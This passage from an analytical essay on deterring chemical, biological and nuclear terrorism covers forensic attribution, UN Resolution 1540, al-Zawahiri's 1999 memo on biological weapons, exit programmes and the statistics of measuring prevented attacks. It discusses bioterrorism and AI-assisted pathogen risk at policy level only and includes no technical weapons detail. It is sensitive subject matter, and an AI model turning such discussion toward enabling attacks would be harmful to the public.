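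Suppose that 2,000 laboratory stocks could have been the source and that one unrelated stock in 1,000 would match by chance. A complete search would then find, on average, two chance matches as well as the true source. If investigators have samples from only half the stocks and find exactly one match, it is as likely to be a chance match as the true source. Other evidence can improve these odds, but even a certain match identifies only the stock, not the person who used it. In the anthrax letters case, the FBI still had to rule out everyone else with access to the batch.

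The limits of forensics matter most for deterring sponsors and insiders, who hope to escape blame. Better forensics would hardly change the decision of an attacker who expects to die or plans to claim responsibility.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such activity, and control related materials through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export controls.

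The resolution can support both denial and punishment, because it makes materials harder to obtain and gives prosecutors in each country a law to use against suppliers. Morgan argues in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* that legal duties on states change how deterrence works, although deeply motivated terrorists remain very hard to deter. A government that neglects its laboratories would be breaking a binding rule, so other states could press it to improve without proving that it supports terrorism.

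A law achieves little without inspectors, trained customs officers and courts to apply it. D'Agostino and Martin (2009), in *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, judged that export controls had achieved limited success. At the time, the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, left out many developing countries with growing biotechnology industries. Most biological equipment also has legitimate uses, so a government cannot simply ban it.

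### Al-Zawahiri's memo and the publicity problem

After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a message Cullison found on one of them, which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Atif on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri said that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simple they were to produce. The two men started a small weapons programme the following month.

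The memo is unusually good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, not trying to frighten the public. One possible source of the warnings is a television appearance in November 1997 in which William Cohen, the US defense secretary, held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington's population. But George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum's sarin attack in 1995, and al-Qaeda's search for uranium had begun even earlier. American warnings therefore probably directed an existing ambition to kill on a large scale towards biology.

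Al-Zawahiri was struck by warnings that biological weapons were easy to make. The warnings misled him, since al-Qaeda never produced one. Warnings about AI could have a similar effect. According to the abstract of Bergen's article for CTC Sentinel, terrorists "will likely be able to create pathogens", and such statements may make readers think an attack is more likely to succeed. They also point readers to a tool that anyone can use at home, whereas al-Zawahiri thought he needed to find a specialist.

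One memo cannot show how often this happens. Public alarm grew enormously after 2001, yet CBRN events in START's database have generally declined since about 2000. The decline is evidence against a large effect, but counterterrorism also intensified and may have hidden a smaller one. AI companies could test the idea by checking whether requests about biological weapons rise after prominent warnings. Most of any increase would probably come from curious people, so the companies would have to look for users who persisted.

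Keeping quiet also has serious drawbacks. D'Agostino and Martin propose training life scientists to recognize biological threats and teaching the public how to respond, neither of which a government can do in secret. Voters and legislators also need to know about a danger before they can judge whether officials and companies are handling it well. Publication lets critics check official claims. D'Agostino and Martin, for example, thought an official American commission had arguably failed to substantiate its forecast of an attack by the end of 2013.

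Officials also can't hide the power of disease by staying silent, because everyone saw it in the COVID-19 pandemic, more clearly than any official warning could have shown it. Harmouch quotes al-Qaeda's commentary on the pandemic, which described armies and security services as "pinned down by an invisible enemy".

The memo therefore supports careful wording more than secrecy. Officials can say that a danger exists and what they are doing about it without claiming that an attack would be easy. Davis and Jenkins observe that deterrence weakens when terrorists think they can cause extreme disruption, so public statements should also describe how the country would recover.

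### Helping people before they plan an attack

Deterrence is aimed at people who are already considering an attack. Other programmes try to help people before they reach that point, or after they have joined a violent movement but before they commit to mass killing.

Exit programmes offer members of extremist groups counselling, protection and help with work or housing. Davis and Jenkins write that some members become disillusioned but have no easy way out, and that leaders who argue for restraint may risk being killed as traitors. Exit programmes are unlikely to change a committed leader's mind, but they could remove the helpers that a long project needs.

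The case of Yazid Sufaat, the former head of al-Qaeda's anthrax work, shows how hard it is to judge whether rehabilitation has worked. Malaysia released him in 2008, saying he had shown remorse after almost seven years of rehabilitation. But a prisoner has an obvious reason to express remorse, and the officials who released Yazid had an interest in believing him. His conduct in the years after his release would be much better evidence.

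Threat assessment teams bring together police officers, psychologists, school staff and others to consider worrying behaviour and decide how to respond. They might arrange treatment, remove access to guns or keep in regular contact. Crisis services help people who are suicidal or close to losing control. Many mass shooters were suicidal, and people around lone attackers had often noticed something wrong, so there are opportunities to intervene. These services are worth funding even if their effect on terrorism is unknown, because they would help many people who were never going to attack anyone.

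A trial that counted attacks would have to be very large. Suppose one in 1,000 people referred to a programme would otherwise commit a serious attack, and the programme halves this rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 people in the programme and another 47,000 outside it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. CBRN attacks are far rarer, so no realistic trial would be large enough to detect an effect on them. Evaluators therefore have to measure more common outcomes, such as suicide attempts, other violence and whether participants leave extremist groups.

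### Measuring attacks that do not happen

The same problem affects every kind of deterrence. Suppose that serious CBRN attempts occur once a decade on average and that a new policy might halve the rate. The chance of ten years without an attempt would be 37 percent if the policy did nothing and 61 percent if it worked. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should then be only 62 percent confident that the policy worked. Reaching 95 percent would take about 60 years without an attempt.

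Harmouch, who credits American and allied pressure with stopping al-Qaeda's weapons projects, warns that this pressure has weakened. In 2024 the UN reported up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan. If pressure was the main obstacle, attempts should eventually increase. START's records show no increase up to mid-2024, but American forces had left Afghanistan less than three years earlier, and a secret programme could take longer than that to come to light.

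Researchers can learn more from people who considered an attack and changed their minds. Finding out why they gave up would help show whether the reason was fear of punishment, technical difficulty or a preference for bombs. The prison interviews with Aum's leaders, a rare example of such evidence, suggest that police pressure delayed the group without weakening its commitment.
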